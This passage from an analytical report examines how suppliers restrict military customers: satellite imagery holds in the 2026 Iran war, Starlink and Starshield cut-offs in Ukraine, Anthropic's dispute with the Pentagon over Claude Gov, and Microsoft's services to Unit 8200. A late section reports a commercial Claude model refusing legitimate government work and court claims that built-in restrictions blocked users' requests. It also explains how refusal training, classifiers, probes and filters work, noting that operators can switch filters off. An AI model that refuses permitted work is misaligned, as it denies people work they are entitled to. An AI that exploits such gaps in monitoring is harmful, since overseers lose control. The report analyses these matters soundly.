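During the 2026 Iran war, satellite companies themselves limited the images they released. Planet Labs extended its delay from four days to 14, and a spokesperson said this was "Planet's decision" and not a government directive, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet then withheld images indefinitely, going back to 8 March. The US government had requested this hold but asked companies to act "voluntarily", according to an email from Planet quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Vantor, one of Maxar's successors, also restricted images of the region but said it had received no explicit request. But three sources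 describing the industry as a whole said officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026).

Washington had the legal power to order companies to withhold images for national security, under a provision called "shutter control" in the federal licence that every American imaging company needs. The government has never formally used this power. Instead, at the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. By 2026 Planet and Vantor both had contracts with US intelligence agencies, and defence and intelligence had become the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. Companies with such ties to the government can refuse a voluntary request, but they have strong reasons to agree.

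The government's reason was that Iran could use the images to target American troops. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved that problem. He guessed that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. Satellite images had already helped show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people.

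The restrictions did not stop others from publishing. The Chinese company MizarVision kept posting images of US forces, and Europe's Airbus kept selling to news organisations. The Washington Post checked pictures released by Iran against older Planet images and images from Copernicus, the European Union's free satellite programme, and found damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. Having several suppliers therefore weakened Washington's control, but it may also have helped Iran. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, alleges that Airbus satellites were the most plausible source of MizarVision's images of a base that Iran later struck, according to the committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of US Military Assets to China*.

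Planet had restored its Middle East imagery by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But at the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet, at Washington's request, had imposed limits that also affected images of Gaza and southern Lebanon. Congress may make such limits mandatory. The House intelligence committee has approved a bill under which the government would block companies from publishing sensitive images, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*.

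### Replaceable models and the right to go back

Wei and Shu want the state to own a layer of software between the AI models and the people who use them. Each model would return its answers in a common format, so the military could replace one without rebuilding everything around it. The state's software would choose a model for each task, check the answer against the military's own rules, send difficult cases to more senior people and keep a log. If a supplier withdrew, the system would switch to another model or to a reduced service designed in advance. Wei and Shu suggest buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, left or failed certification.

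This would give the military most of the leverage that a company gets from threatening to leave. But the military would have to pay for and test models it might rarely use, and accept that the backup could be worse. Nobody has shown that the design works. Wei and Shu offer no experiment and keep the architecture's internal methods secret. State-owned software also can't easily remove a refusal that a lab has trained into its model. It can send the request to a different model, but this doesn't help if every available model refuses.

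The Pentagon is well placed to use such a system because it has eight suppliers. But eight American suppliers could all restrict a foreign army's access at the same time. Planet and Vantor compete with each other, yet both restricted their images during the same war. A customer that worries about the US government needs suppliers in more than one country.

A cheaper remedy is a contract under which the supplier might have to give six months' warning before ending a service, let the customer stay on a particular version of a model, and restore the old version if an update caused problems. The company could still leave, but the customer would have time to find a replacement. The Pentagon already has some of this protection on classified networks, where Anthropic can't alter a model after handing it over. For other customers, the supplier would have to keep old models running, and would presumably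 charge for it. A customer that stayed on an old version would also miss the fixes in later ones.

Such a contract binds the company but not its government. A foreign ministry entitled to six months' notice could still lose service overnight if Washington ordered a cut-off. The US order of June 2026 on the strongest AI models made that possibility harder to dismiss.

### Open weights and aggressors

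An army that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it. Control of the model passes from its maker to whoever runs it, who also has to pay for the chips, engineers and security that a supplier would otherwise provide.

If Ukraine can download a model, so can Russia. They may not benefit equally, because running a model takes chips, and a larger country can usually afford more of them. The EU faced a similar problem with Copernicus, its satellite programme, which publishes its images for everyone. The EU delayed some images to keep other states from using them against Europe or its allies. It could do this because satellites take new pictures all the time, but a lab can't delay a model it has already published.

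Supporters of open weights can reply that an aggressor usually has other sources. Several news organisations reported that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia, so the American restrictions probably hurt journalists more than they hurt Iran. If the same is true of AI, openness helps the weaker side most, because it has fewer alternatives. The case for publishing a model is therefore good when an aggressor could already get something similar, and much worse when the model is far ahead of anything the aggressor could build or buy. A lab could account for this by publishing only its older models, which would give dependent states a fallback but not the best available technology.

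### Whether a small state can afford independence

A state with its own AI system isn't subject to control by a foreign company or that company's government. The state's own government gains that power instead, which has both benefits and drawbacks where citizens can't vote the government out.

Some Gulf states have tried to make their imagery more independent. The United Arab Emirates started before the Iran war and has gone furthest. Its five radar satellites, launched between August 2024 and November 2025, work at night and through cloud. The UAE decides where they point, and Washington can't switch them off. But *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) notes that the UAE made them with a Finnish company whose exports are subject to European controls. Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites, but European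 companies built Turkey's sharpest optical satellite and China launched all of Pakistan's. Kelevitch concludes that the Gulf states have only changed whom they depend on.

This is a little harsh on the UAE, because depending on another country to build a system is less dangerous than depending on it to run the system every day. A satellite already in orbit keeps taking pictures if its manufacturer stops selling, but a customer of an American imaging service can lose access to new pictures as soon as the next day.

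Independence in AI would cost far more. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected training a frontier model to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. On his figures, the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a five-gigawatt data centre, which would use as much power as a city of a million people. Even a government that could pay for this would struggle to become independent, because many steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies worldwide.

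A small state can instead own the systems it most needs to control. Ukraine did this with Delta, which began as a digital map of the battlefield and grew into software that most of the country's armed forces use, according to Bienvenue and colleagues. A state that owns the software it uses to store its data and direct its forces can rent an AI model from abroad and lose much less if the supplier leaves.

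Germany has bought something in between for its civil authorities. Planet will give them dedicated satellite time and a data platform hosted in Europe (Planet, 2026). This should stop other customers from taking up satellite time that Germany needs, but Planet is still an American company, and the US government has already persuaded it to withhold images.

### Public and joint ownership

Belfield proposes sharing the cost through a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Companies would still help develop frontier models but could no longer decide alone who gets them. Belfield thinks such a partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by technology companies or single states.

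The partnership could also concentrate power further. If one lab turns a country away today, that country can try another, but it would have no other supplier among the allies if the partnership had absorbed all the labs. Since the United States would lead the project, its partners might end up depending on one American-led institution instead of several American companies. They could ask for a rule that several members must agree before anyone loses access. That would make it harder for Washington to cut off a member that displeased it, but also harder to cut off one that had started a war of aggression.

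Copernicus gives some idea of how a publicly owned system behaves under pressure. In October 2026 the investigative outlet Bellingcat discovered that, from March, Copernicus had published images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours late. The European Commission then admitted to restrictions but would not say which places they covered, according to Agence France-Presse's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). In July the EU had also announced a delay for the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, but it declared the decision void two weeks later.

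Copernicus's users fared better than Planet's, because getting an image a day late is much better than not getting it at all. But public ownership did not prevent the US government from influencing Copernicus, and Planet at least told its customers what it was withholding. A public system would be easier to hold to account if it had to publish every restriction and the reason for it.

Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, hopes to avoid depending on either companies or governments. His nonprofit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups, with no financial ties to any government and a base outside US control. The nonprofit still has to raise the money and find a host country. International space law requires a state to authorise and supervise private satellites, so the host government would have some power over it.

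## Does a company's choice change the fighting? Starlink in Ukraine

All five views assume that a company's access decision can change a war. Starlink is the best test because SpaceX has made several such decisions in the same war and both armies have lost service. The record suggests that losing a network can hurt an army within hours. How long the damage lasts depends mostly on whether the army has a substitute. Russia found partial substitutes within days, but Ukraine still has none for some of its drones.

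### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, Mykhailo Fedorov asked Musk for Starlink in a public tweet. SpaceX activated the service across the country, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February. SpaceX could move this fast partly because it had been negotiating with Ukraine for about six weeks and was only waiting for formal approval, and its executives decided to accept the tweet as that approval.

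Soldiers soon used the terminals to fight. They uploaded pictures of possible targets, and their commanders chose where to fire. Drone crews sent back live video to correct artillery fire. The dishes are small and connect to the satellites over narrow beams, so Russia found them hard to jam. By August 2022 Ukraine had more than 20,000 terminals.

SpaceX donated about 3,700 of the first 5,000 terminals, but by the autumn other governments and organisations had paid some or all of the cost of about 85% of all the terminals sent. SpaceX paid a larger share of the cost of the connection, which it put at nearly $20 million a month. In July, Ukraine's top general asked Musk for 6,200 more terminals, and SpaceX told him to ask the Pentagon. In September, SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon asking for money. It said it could not fund the service indefinitely, and estimated the cost at almost $380 million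 a year. After the request leaked in October, Musk promised to keep paying. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, was furious. She said the Pentagon had a cheque for $145 million ready to hand over.

The Pentagon finally signed a contract in June 2023. Its terms are secret, but it reportedly covered 400 to 500 terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. SpaceX had also created Starshield, a more heavily encrypted service for governments. Musk said Starlink should stay civilian and the US government should own and control Starshield. This arrangement was supposed to keep Musk from making decisions about the war. It also meant that Ukrainian soldiers who lost their connection could no longer be sure whether SpaceX or the US government was responsible.

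Ukraine meanwhile came to rely on SpaceX for attacks as well as communication. In February 2023 Shotwell said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling combat drones over Starlink. These steps evidently did not last. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) reports that Ukraine now has many air, sea and land drones carrying SpaceX terminals, and that the terminals helped one corps strike Russian supply lines up to 150 miles away.

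### Sevastopol: coverage that was already off

In September 2022 Ukraine sent boats packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and steered them using Starlink. The operators lost contact with the boats near the coast. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to turn on coverage, and he refused. Most of the boats sank or destroyed themselves, and two returned.

Musk did not switch off Starlink in the middle of this attack, though many people still believe he did. The belief comes largely from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which described a secret order to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Isaacson withdrew the claim within days of publication, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, supported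 this version, saying his own people had found no coverage there.

One member of the Ukrainian team remembers it differently, saying that Musk cut the link when the boats were 70 kilometres from a Russian frigate. But boats that sail out of coverage lose their connection just as suddenly, so the loss he remembers fits either version. It is also unclear whether the coverage had ever been active. The Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, wrote in its correction that Musk had disabled it before the attack, whereas Musk says it was never active. In both accounts, the area already had no coverage when the boats sailed into it.

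SpaceX still deserves criticism if suppliers ought to state their limits in advance. Isaacson writes that Musk had a policy against coverage near Crimea and that the Ukrainians who planned the attack did not know about it.

The refusal protected the Russian fleet for about a month at most. Ukrainian engineers studied the two boats that came back, and in late October Ukraine successfully attacked the same harbour with seven similar boats. The September attack was the first of its kind and might have failed anyway.

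Musk said he refused because he feared that sinking the fleet would lead to a much bigger war, and because US sanctions prevented him from activating Starlink in Crimea without the government's permission. But according to another member of the Ukrainian team, American officials told Ukraine that SpaceX was a private company and they could not put pressure on it, which suggests the officials thought the decision was Musk's.

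### The reported order during the Kherson offensive

A more serious allegation emerged in July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022, while Ukraine was advancing in the south. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals lost service, Ukrainian troops lost contact with each other and with their surveillance drones, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

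Ukrainian troops had complained about such failures at the time. In October 2022 officials described "catastrophic" losses of communication along the front. Some commanders had to move dangerously close to the fighting to get within radio range, and officials said soldiers had died as a result. But the outages may also have happened without anyone ordering them. Starlink did not work in Russian-held territory, and Ukraine had to ask SpaceX to extend the service as its troops advanced, so units that moved forward before SpaceX did so would have lost their connection.

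This delay could explain why terminals failed in newly liberated villages, but not why working terminals would lose service without being moved, as Reuters described. The report is therefore plausible, though it relies on anonymous sources and SpaceX disputes it.

If the order was real, it is the clearest case of the company acting alone. No government is known to have asked for it, the troops had no warning, and the public did not learn of it for almost three years. The outage may have caused deaths and let some Russian troops escape, but it did not change the outcome of the campaign. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson on 11 November.

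### Two years in which Russia used the network

Ukraine's military intelligence confirmed in February 2024 that Russian units in occupied territory were using Starlink too. Ukrainian officers believed the Russians had thousands of terminals. SpaceX does not sell to Russia, so the Russians bought from middlemen, reportedly including some in Dubai. The sellers registered the accounts in other countries.

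SpaceX promised to deactivate any terminal it confirmed was in unauthorised hands, but it was hard to tell who was using one. Two terminals a few kilometres apart on opposite sides of the front look much alike to a satellite company, and blocking the whole area would have cut off Ukrainian soldiers too. Ukraine had also spent the previous two years asking for more coverage in occupied territory because its own drones needed it there.

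In May 2024 the Pentagon said it had worked with Ukraine and SpaceX to block Russian forces from using Starlink. The block did not last, and that September Ukrainians found a Starlink terminal in the wreckage of a Russian attack drone. A satellite link makes a cheap drone much more dangerous because it lets a pilot watch live video and steer the drone far beyond the range of an ordinary radio.

SpaceX probably helped Russia more by failing to stop Russian troops from using Starlink than by refusing to extend its coverage at Sevastopol, though nobody has measured either effect. The refusal delayed one attack by weeks, while the Russian army had about two years to build Starlink into the way it fought. SpaceX seems not to have wanted this, and some of the obstacles to preventing it were real. But the eventual solution was a list of registered terminals, which required no new satellites, and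 SpaceX, Ukraine and the Pentagon could perhaps have set one up much earlier.

### How SpaceX cut the Russians off

SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry solved the problem in stages at the start of February 2026. SpaceX first set a speed limit and disconnected any terminal that exceeded it. This could ground Russian drones without cutting off stationary terminals in trenches. The limit was quick to impose, but it applied to Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones.

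The whitelist used registration instead of guesswork to determine which terminals stayed connected. Ukrainian soldiers, businesses and households registered theirs, and SpaceX then disconnected the rest. Accounts date the cut-off between 1 and 5 February, probably because they count from different stages. The earliest dates fit the speed limit, while OSW dates the disconnection of unregistered terminals to 5 February, which is the best date for the cut-off itself.

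Here SpaceX worked with the government whose territory it was serving. The ministry knew which terminals belonged to its own side, and SpaceX could not have worked that out alone.

### What the cut-off did to Russia's army

By one count, Russian forces launched 56 assaults on the day after the cut-off, compared with 80 to 110 a day before it, a fall of between 30% and 49%. The cut-off may well have contributed, since the drop came right after it and took the count well below the earlier range.

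One day's count can't establish this. The number of assaults also depends on the weather, ammunition and whether units are resting or moving. The earlier figures varied by 30 assaults from one day to another. People are also more likely to quote a striking day than an ordinary one. Better evidence would come from comparing several weeks before and after, or comparing units that relied heavily on Starlink with units that did not.

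Ukraine also reportedly regained 201 square kilometres in the fighting that followed, roughly 0.03% of the country. That was a good result in a war where the front moves slowly, but it is hard to say how much of it Ukraine owed to SpaceX. Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February. According to OSW, they were thought to have advanced five kilometres into Russian-held ground near Dobropillia, although some Ukrainian sources disputed this. An army does not usually prepare an attack like that in three days. Ukraine may have timed it to follow the cut-off, or it may have planned to attack anyway and been lucky.

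Elsewhere, the Russians kept advancing despite the cut-off. In the same week they took the town of Shakhove after months of fighting, regained parts of Kupiansk and came within about 15 kilometres of Sloviansk.

The worst disruption was short. Four days after the cut-off, Russia began supplying the front with substitute terminals that used its own Yamal and Express satellites. It also guided more of its drones over mesh networks, in which each radio passes signals on to the next. Both substitutes have drawbacks, and OSW doubted at the time whether Russia could fully replace Starlink, which the Russians had preferred because it was widely available, reliable and easy to use.

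Some of the damage seems to have lasted into the spring. Andrey Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Moscow's city assembly, said the cut-off had stopped planned strikes and caused a crisis at the front. He is not a soldier, but he had little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success. According to accounts of the offensive Ukraine began in April, Russian units in the south were still using outdated maps because of gaps in their communications, and Ukraine advanced 10 to 12 kilometres there. Ukraine then retook at least 277 square kilometres around Lyman over the summer, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). By then, too much else had changed to credit those gains to a decision made in February.

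Russia still considered Starlink worth attacking. In August it announced a jammer that is supposed to overload terminals. Reports of the area it would cover vary from 20 to more than 1,200 square kilometres.

### The speed cap on Ukraine

In October 2026 Ukraine found that a speed limit could also work against it. On 14 October, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the government on military communications, reported that Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones had stopped working above 100 miles (161 kilometres) an hour. He said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Ukraine had received no warning and had to abandon some missions. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield* reports that some drones stopped in mid-flight and fell.

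The cap hurt air defence most. Russia increasingly attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with jet-powered drones, and Ukraine tries to ram them with fast interceptor drones that it steers over Starshield. An interceptor that loses its connection above 161 kilometres an hour can't chase a jet-powered drone. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russian drones were hitting electrical substations for this reason. Cook reports that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, expected the cap to put much more strain on Ukraine's fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles.

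Attack drones could still fly, but more slowly, and some of Ukraine's most-used models lost half their speed. A drone that could previously fly at 320 kilometres an hour would now need 75 minutes instead of about 38 to reach a target 200 kilometres away, giving the Russians twice as long to shoot it down. Rob Lee, a senior fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Altman in November that the Russians were intercepting more of these drones, but he thought it was too early to judge the effect on the battlefield.

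Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who wanted the cap lifted, so they had good reason to emphasise the harm. Ukraine's prime minister also said that Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August, so more would have got through even if every interceptor had worked perfectly. The cap must have made this worse, but the figures do not show by how much.

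Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded the corps that led the summer offensive near Lyman, was more restrained. According to Cook, he told Ukrainian media in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more. His view deserves some weight because it did not help Ukraine's case for lifting the cap. It also fits what happened to Russia in February. Soldiers on the ground can fall back on radios, cables and slower drones, and the front line barely moves. But catching a jet-powered drone takes a fast connection over a wide area, and Ukraine had no other source of one.

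Musk has said that without Starlink "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). The Russian army lost Starlink in February and did not collapse, which is some reason to doubt him. But Ukraine depends on the network far more than Russia did, and has had years to build its defences around it. The Ukrainian government is developing its own satellite system, but admits that this won't come close to replacing Starlink.

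### Who ordered the cap

For ten days, everyone who could have ordered the cap denied doing so. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Ukraine's terminals did not have access to the Starshield military package at the time, and denied that the White House had ordered the cap. Pete Hegseth also denied ordering it and said the provider's terms of service entitled it to make such decisions, according to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026).

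News organisations gave different accounts of who was behind the restriction. The Telegraph reported that Musk had urged President Trump to restrict the service (Murdoch, 2026, *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine*). Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, but did not say who gave it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given the order after discussing it with Trump. These reports are easier to reconcile with one another than the denials are, because all of them involve the White House or the president, and SpaceX would have had to make the technical change whoever wanted it.

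The way the cap ended also suggests that Washington had influence over it. The Journal reported that Trump asked Musk on 21 October to lift the restrictions. Trump said the next day that Musk had done so. Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026) reported that they were still in place, but full speed returned on 24 October. Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and the president.

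Musk changed his explanation that same day. He had blamed Washington for ten days, but now said that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). He accused Ukraine of using the civilian Starlink service for offensive drone strikes and said SpaceX had closed this loophole. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*, he still maintained that the government controlled any changes to Starshield.

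Musk's new explanation covers only part of what happened. Breaches of Starlink's terms might justify a limit on Starlink, but they don't explain why Starshield slowed down too. Musk also said that Ukraine could use the civilian service for defence, yet the cap grounded the interceptors that protected its cities. Under Starlink's published terms, which are stricter than he described, the product is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". If SpaceX had enforced those terms literally, it would have disconnected Ukraine's armed drones years ago. It tolerated them through most of the war, so Ukraine had little reason to expect it to start enforcing the terms that week.

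The timing led many Ukrainians to suspect a political motive. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, because high diesel prices were hurting him before the midterm elections. The Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung reported that Ukraine had to promise to stop these attacks to get its full service back. The cap could hardly have prevented the attacks directly. *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) reports that Ukraine was already barred from using Starshield against targets inside Russia, and Ukraine resumed bombing refineries on 15 October, the day after the cap became public. If someone did mean the cap to stop the refinery attacks, the pressure came from the threat to Ukraine's air defence.

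Nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. He declined, and his office called the issue a contractual matter and referred the senators to the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

Ukraine reported the same speed limit again on 12 November, as American negotiators were meeting Vladimir Putin. A SpaceX official told Altman that this was false and that nothing had changed. The company told Ukraine that any problems were technical, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. Zelensky did not believe it. By 27 November he said that Starshield worked normally over territory Ukraine held, but that the limits remained over territory Russia occupied. That pattern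 gives some support to his suspicion, because a technical fault would be unlikely to follow the front line.

SpaceX had used much the same tool in February, when it helped Ukraine ground Russian drones. Ukraine knew then who was making the change and why, had a say in how it would work, and could prepare its own users. In October it had none of these advantages. So a government's involvement doesn't make an access decision legitimate or even predictable, since much depends on which government it is and whether it admits its role. Musk at least publicly explained the refusal at Sevastopol, so people could argue with his reasons.

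In 2022 American officials told the Ukrainians that SpaceX was a private company, and in 2026 its owner told them that the decision belonged to the American government. According to h.ua's *Зеленський* (2026), Zelensky said in late November that SpaceX was responsible for the limits in a technical sense, but he still did not know who had made the political decision.

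## Can a company see and limit what a military customer does?

SpaceX could slow down Ukraine's drones because its network carried their signals. A company that supplies an AI model or cloud storage often knows much less about what its customer is doing. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude on classified networks. Microsoft knew how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using, but learned from a newspaper what one of the ministry's intelligence units kept there.

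### How the limits on a model work

An AI lab can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding the responses it wants and discouraging others. This training changes the model's parameters, so the model still refuses those requests wherever it runs, even when nobody is monitoring its use.

Training a model to refuse is a poor way to enforce Anthropic's two limits, because the model can only act on what it can tell from the request. Suppose an analyst gives Claude two sets of location records and asks whether they belong to the same person. Claude may not be able to tell whether that person is American. Or suppose Claude identifies a vehicle in a photograph as a missile launcher. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare doesn't rule this out if an officer then decides whether to fire, but the photograph looks the same if software will fire automatically. A model trained to refuse all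 such requests would be useless for much of the intelligence work Anthropic permits.

Labs also use filters, separate programs that check prompts or responses while people use the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) mentions classifiers, which typically sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A lab can change a filter without retraining the model. But the filter has to run alongside the model, and whoever runs it can usually turn it off.

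Contract terms can cover things that no software can detect, such as whether an officer really reviewed a target. But they work only if the customer complies, or if the company finds out about a breach and can respond.

| Limit | On the Pentagon's classified networks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Still works in the version Anthropic delivered | Uses that look harmless from the prompt alone |
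| Filters and monitoring | Record a risk score for each prompt, but can't block anything or report to Anthropic | Harm that occurs after the model has answered |
| Contract terms | Still apply, but Anthropic can't check compliance | Any breach that nobody reports |

### What Anthropic can still do with Claude Gov

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to be more permissive than the commercial model in some ways. The commercial model may refuse to work with classified material, while Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to the March court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

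The Pentagon at first believed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. In the memorandum behind the supply chain risk designation, Emil Michael warned that the company could alter the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also worried that the model would "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, though a deployed Claude doesn't change by itself. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do any of this. By then the government's lawyers had stopped defending the claim about interference during operations. They had also mentioned an audit of the Pentagon's existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim it had found any wrongdoing.

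The Pentagon's tests also restrict what Anthropic can do before delivery. Testers give each new model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A limit that Anthropic trains into a model therefore reaches a classified network only if the Pentagon misses it or accepts it. Testers are more likely to miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, and Pete Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models gives them less time to find one.

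Secrecy alone doesn't explain why Anthropic sees so little of how the Pentagon uses Claude. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force, and some Anthropic staff have clearances. The Pentagon could let cleared staff inspect how it uses Claude. If OpenAI's cloud arrangement with the Pentagon works as the company describes, a lab can also apply its filters to classified work as long as it runs the service.

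### Where the two courts disagree

In May, the government told the appeals court in Washington that Anthropic might cut off its service at any time because of its "ideological" views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court ruled for the Pentagon in September, answering that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The majority also cited times when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

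In the California case, the government repeatedly cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with Claude, but that trouble involved the commercial version. The district court saw no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

The incident still supports part of the appeals court's argument. A restriction meant for the general public got in the way of legitimate government work, although nobody at Anthropic had decided to interfere. The same could happen on a military network if Anthropic misjudged what soldiers would need. But the incident is not evidence that Claude Gov refused a military task. Anthropic told the district court that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.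 That is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's statement if Claude Gov refused some of the tasks, but easier if only commercial models did. A list of the refusals, with dates and model versions, would show whether any came from Claude Gov.

The courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. The district court focused on the model version already in use and noted that the Pentagon decides when to adopt the next one. The appeals court thought this gave the Pentagon little protection, because an army can't keep using an old model forever. Both points are right, because Anthropic can't interfere with an operation under way but can affect what the military is able to do after its next upgrade. The courts also applied different laws, which partly explains why they reached opposite results.

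### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). There is little public evidence about particular operations.

The contractor that Anthropic questioned about the Maduro raid was Palantir, according to press reports Anthropic submitted to the appeals court. The district court did not establish how Claude was used in the operation, though Michael considered the use "clearly permitted" under the contractor's existing terms.

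Anthropic had no logs to consult, so asking the contractor was one of the few ways it could learn how the military was using Claude. Michael then cited the question as one of his reasons for treating the company as a security risk. Other suppliers will have noticed, and if a company can lose its military business by asking about a use, it has a strong reason not to ask, even when its contract forbids some uses.

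The US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran war and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News (2026). That description could cover anything from translation to suggesting targets. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that Claude was being used in the conflict around the time of the court's April ruling. President Trump had given the Pentagon six months to stop using it.

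Anthropic knew the Pentagon still had Claude, because Hegseth had ordered the company to keep providing it during those months. But Anthropic had no records of its own that could confirm Axios's report that the Pentagon's use of Claude complied with the company's terms, or disprove the human rights groups' claim that the Pentagon used it for war crimes.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military very little, and it should easily pass an independent check.

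### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft was in a better position than Anthropic to notice misuse because it ran the computers its customer used. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process millions of Palestinian phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. CTech reported that the unit's informal motto for the project was "a million calls an hour". The Guardian's sources said the system had been running since 2022.

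According to SC Media's summary, the Associated Press had also reported that Israel's defence ministry used Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems tied to airstrikes. In May 2025, after press reports, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

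The Guardian's August report led Microsoft to open a second review about a week and a half later. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own contracts, financial records and internal messages, but not the unit's data. In those records they found evidence that supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Smith told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled some services to the unit. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not look at without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

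So Microsoft's view was limited mainly by its own commitments, which exist for good reason. Hospitals, newspapers and most governments wouldn't want their cloud provider reading their files to check for misconduct. But without reading any files, Microsoft could see how much storage and which services its customer was paying for. For about three years, this information did not lead it to stop the project.

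Microsoft also acted too late, seven weeks after the Guardian's August story, so the unit probably lost a convenient service but kept its recordings. The Guardian reported that the archive in the Netherlands held up to 8,000 terabytes, and that the unit moved it out of the country within days of the story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

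Microsoft's action was also narrow. It stopped specific storage and AI services for one unit and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In June 2026 it announced stricter human rights checks on security customers, which may help it spot risky contracts before signing them. The checks will help less if a customer's use changes later, unless Microsoft repeats them and watches for warning signs such as a sudden growth in storage.

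### Project Nimbus

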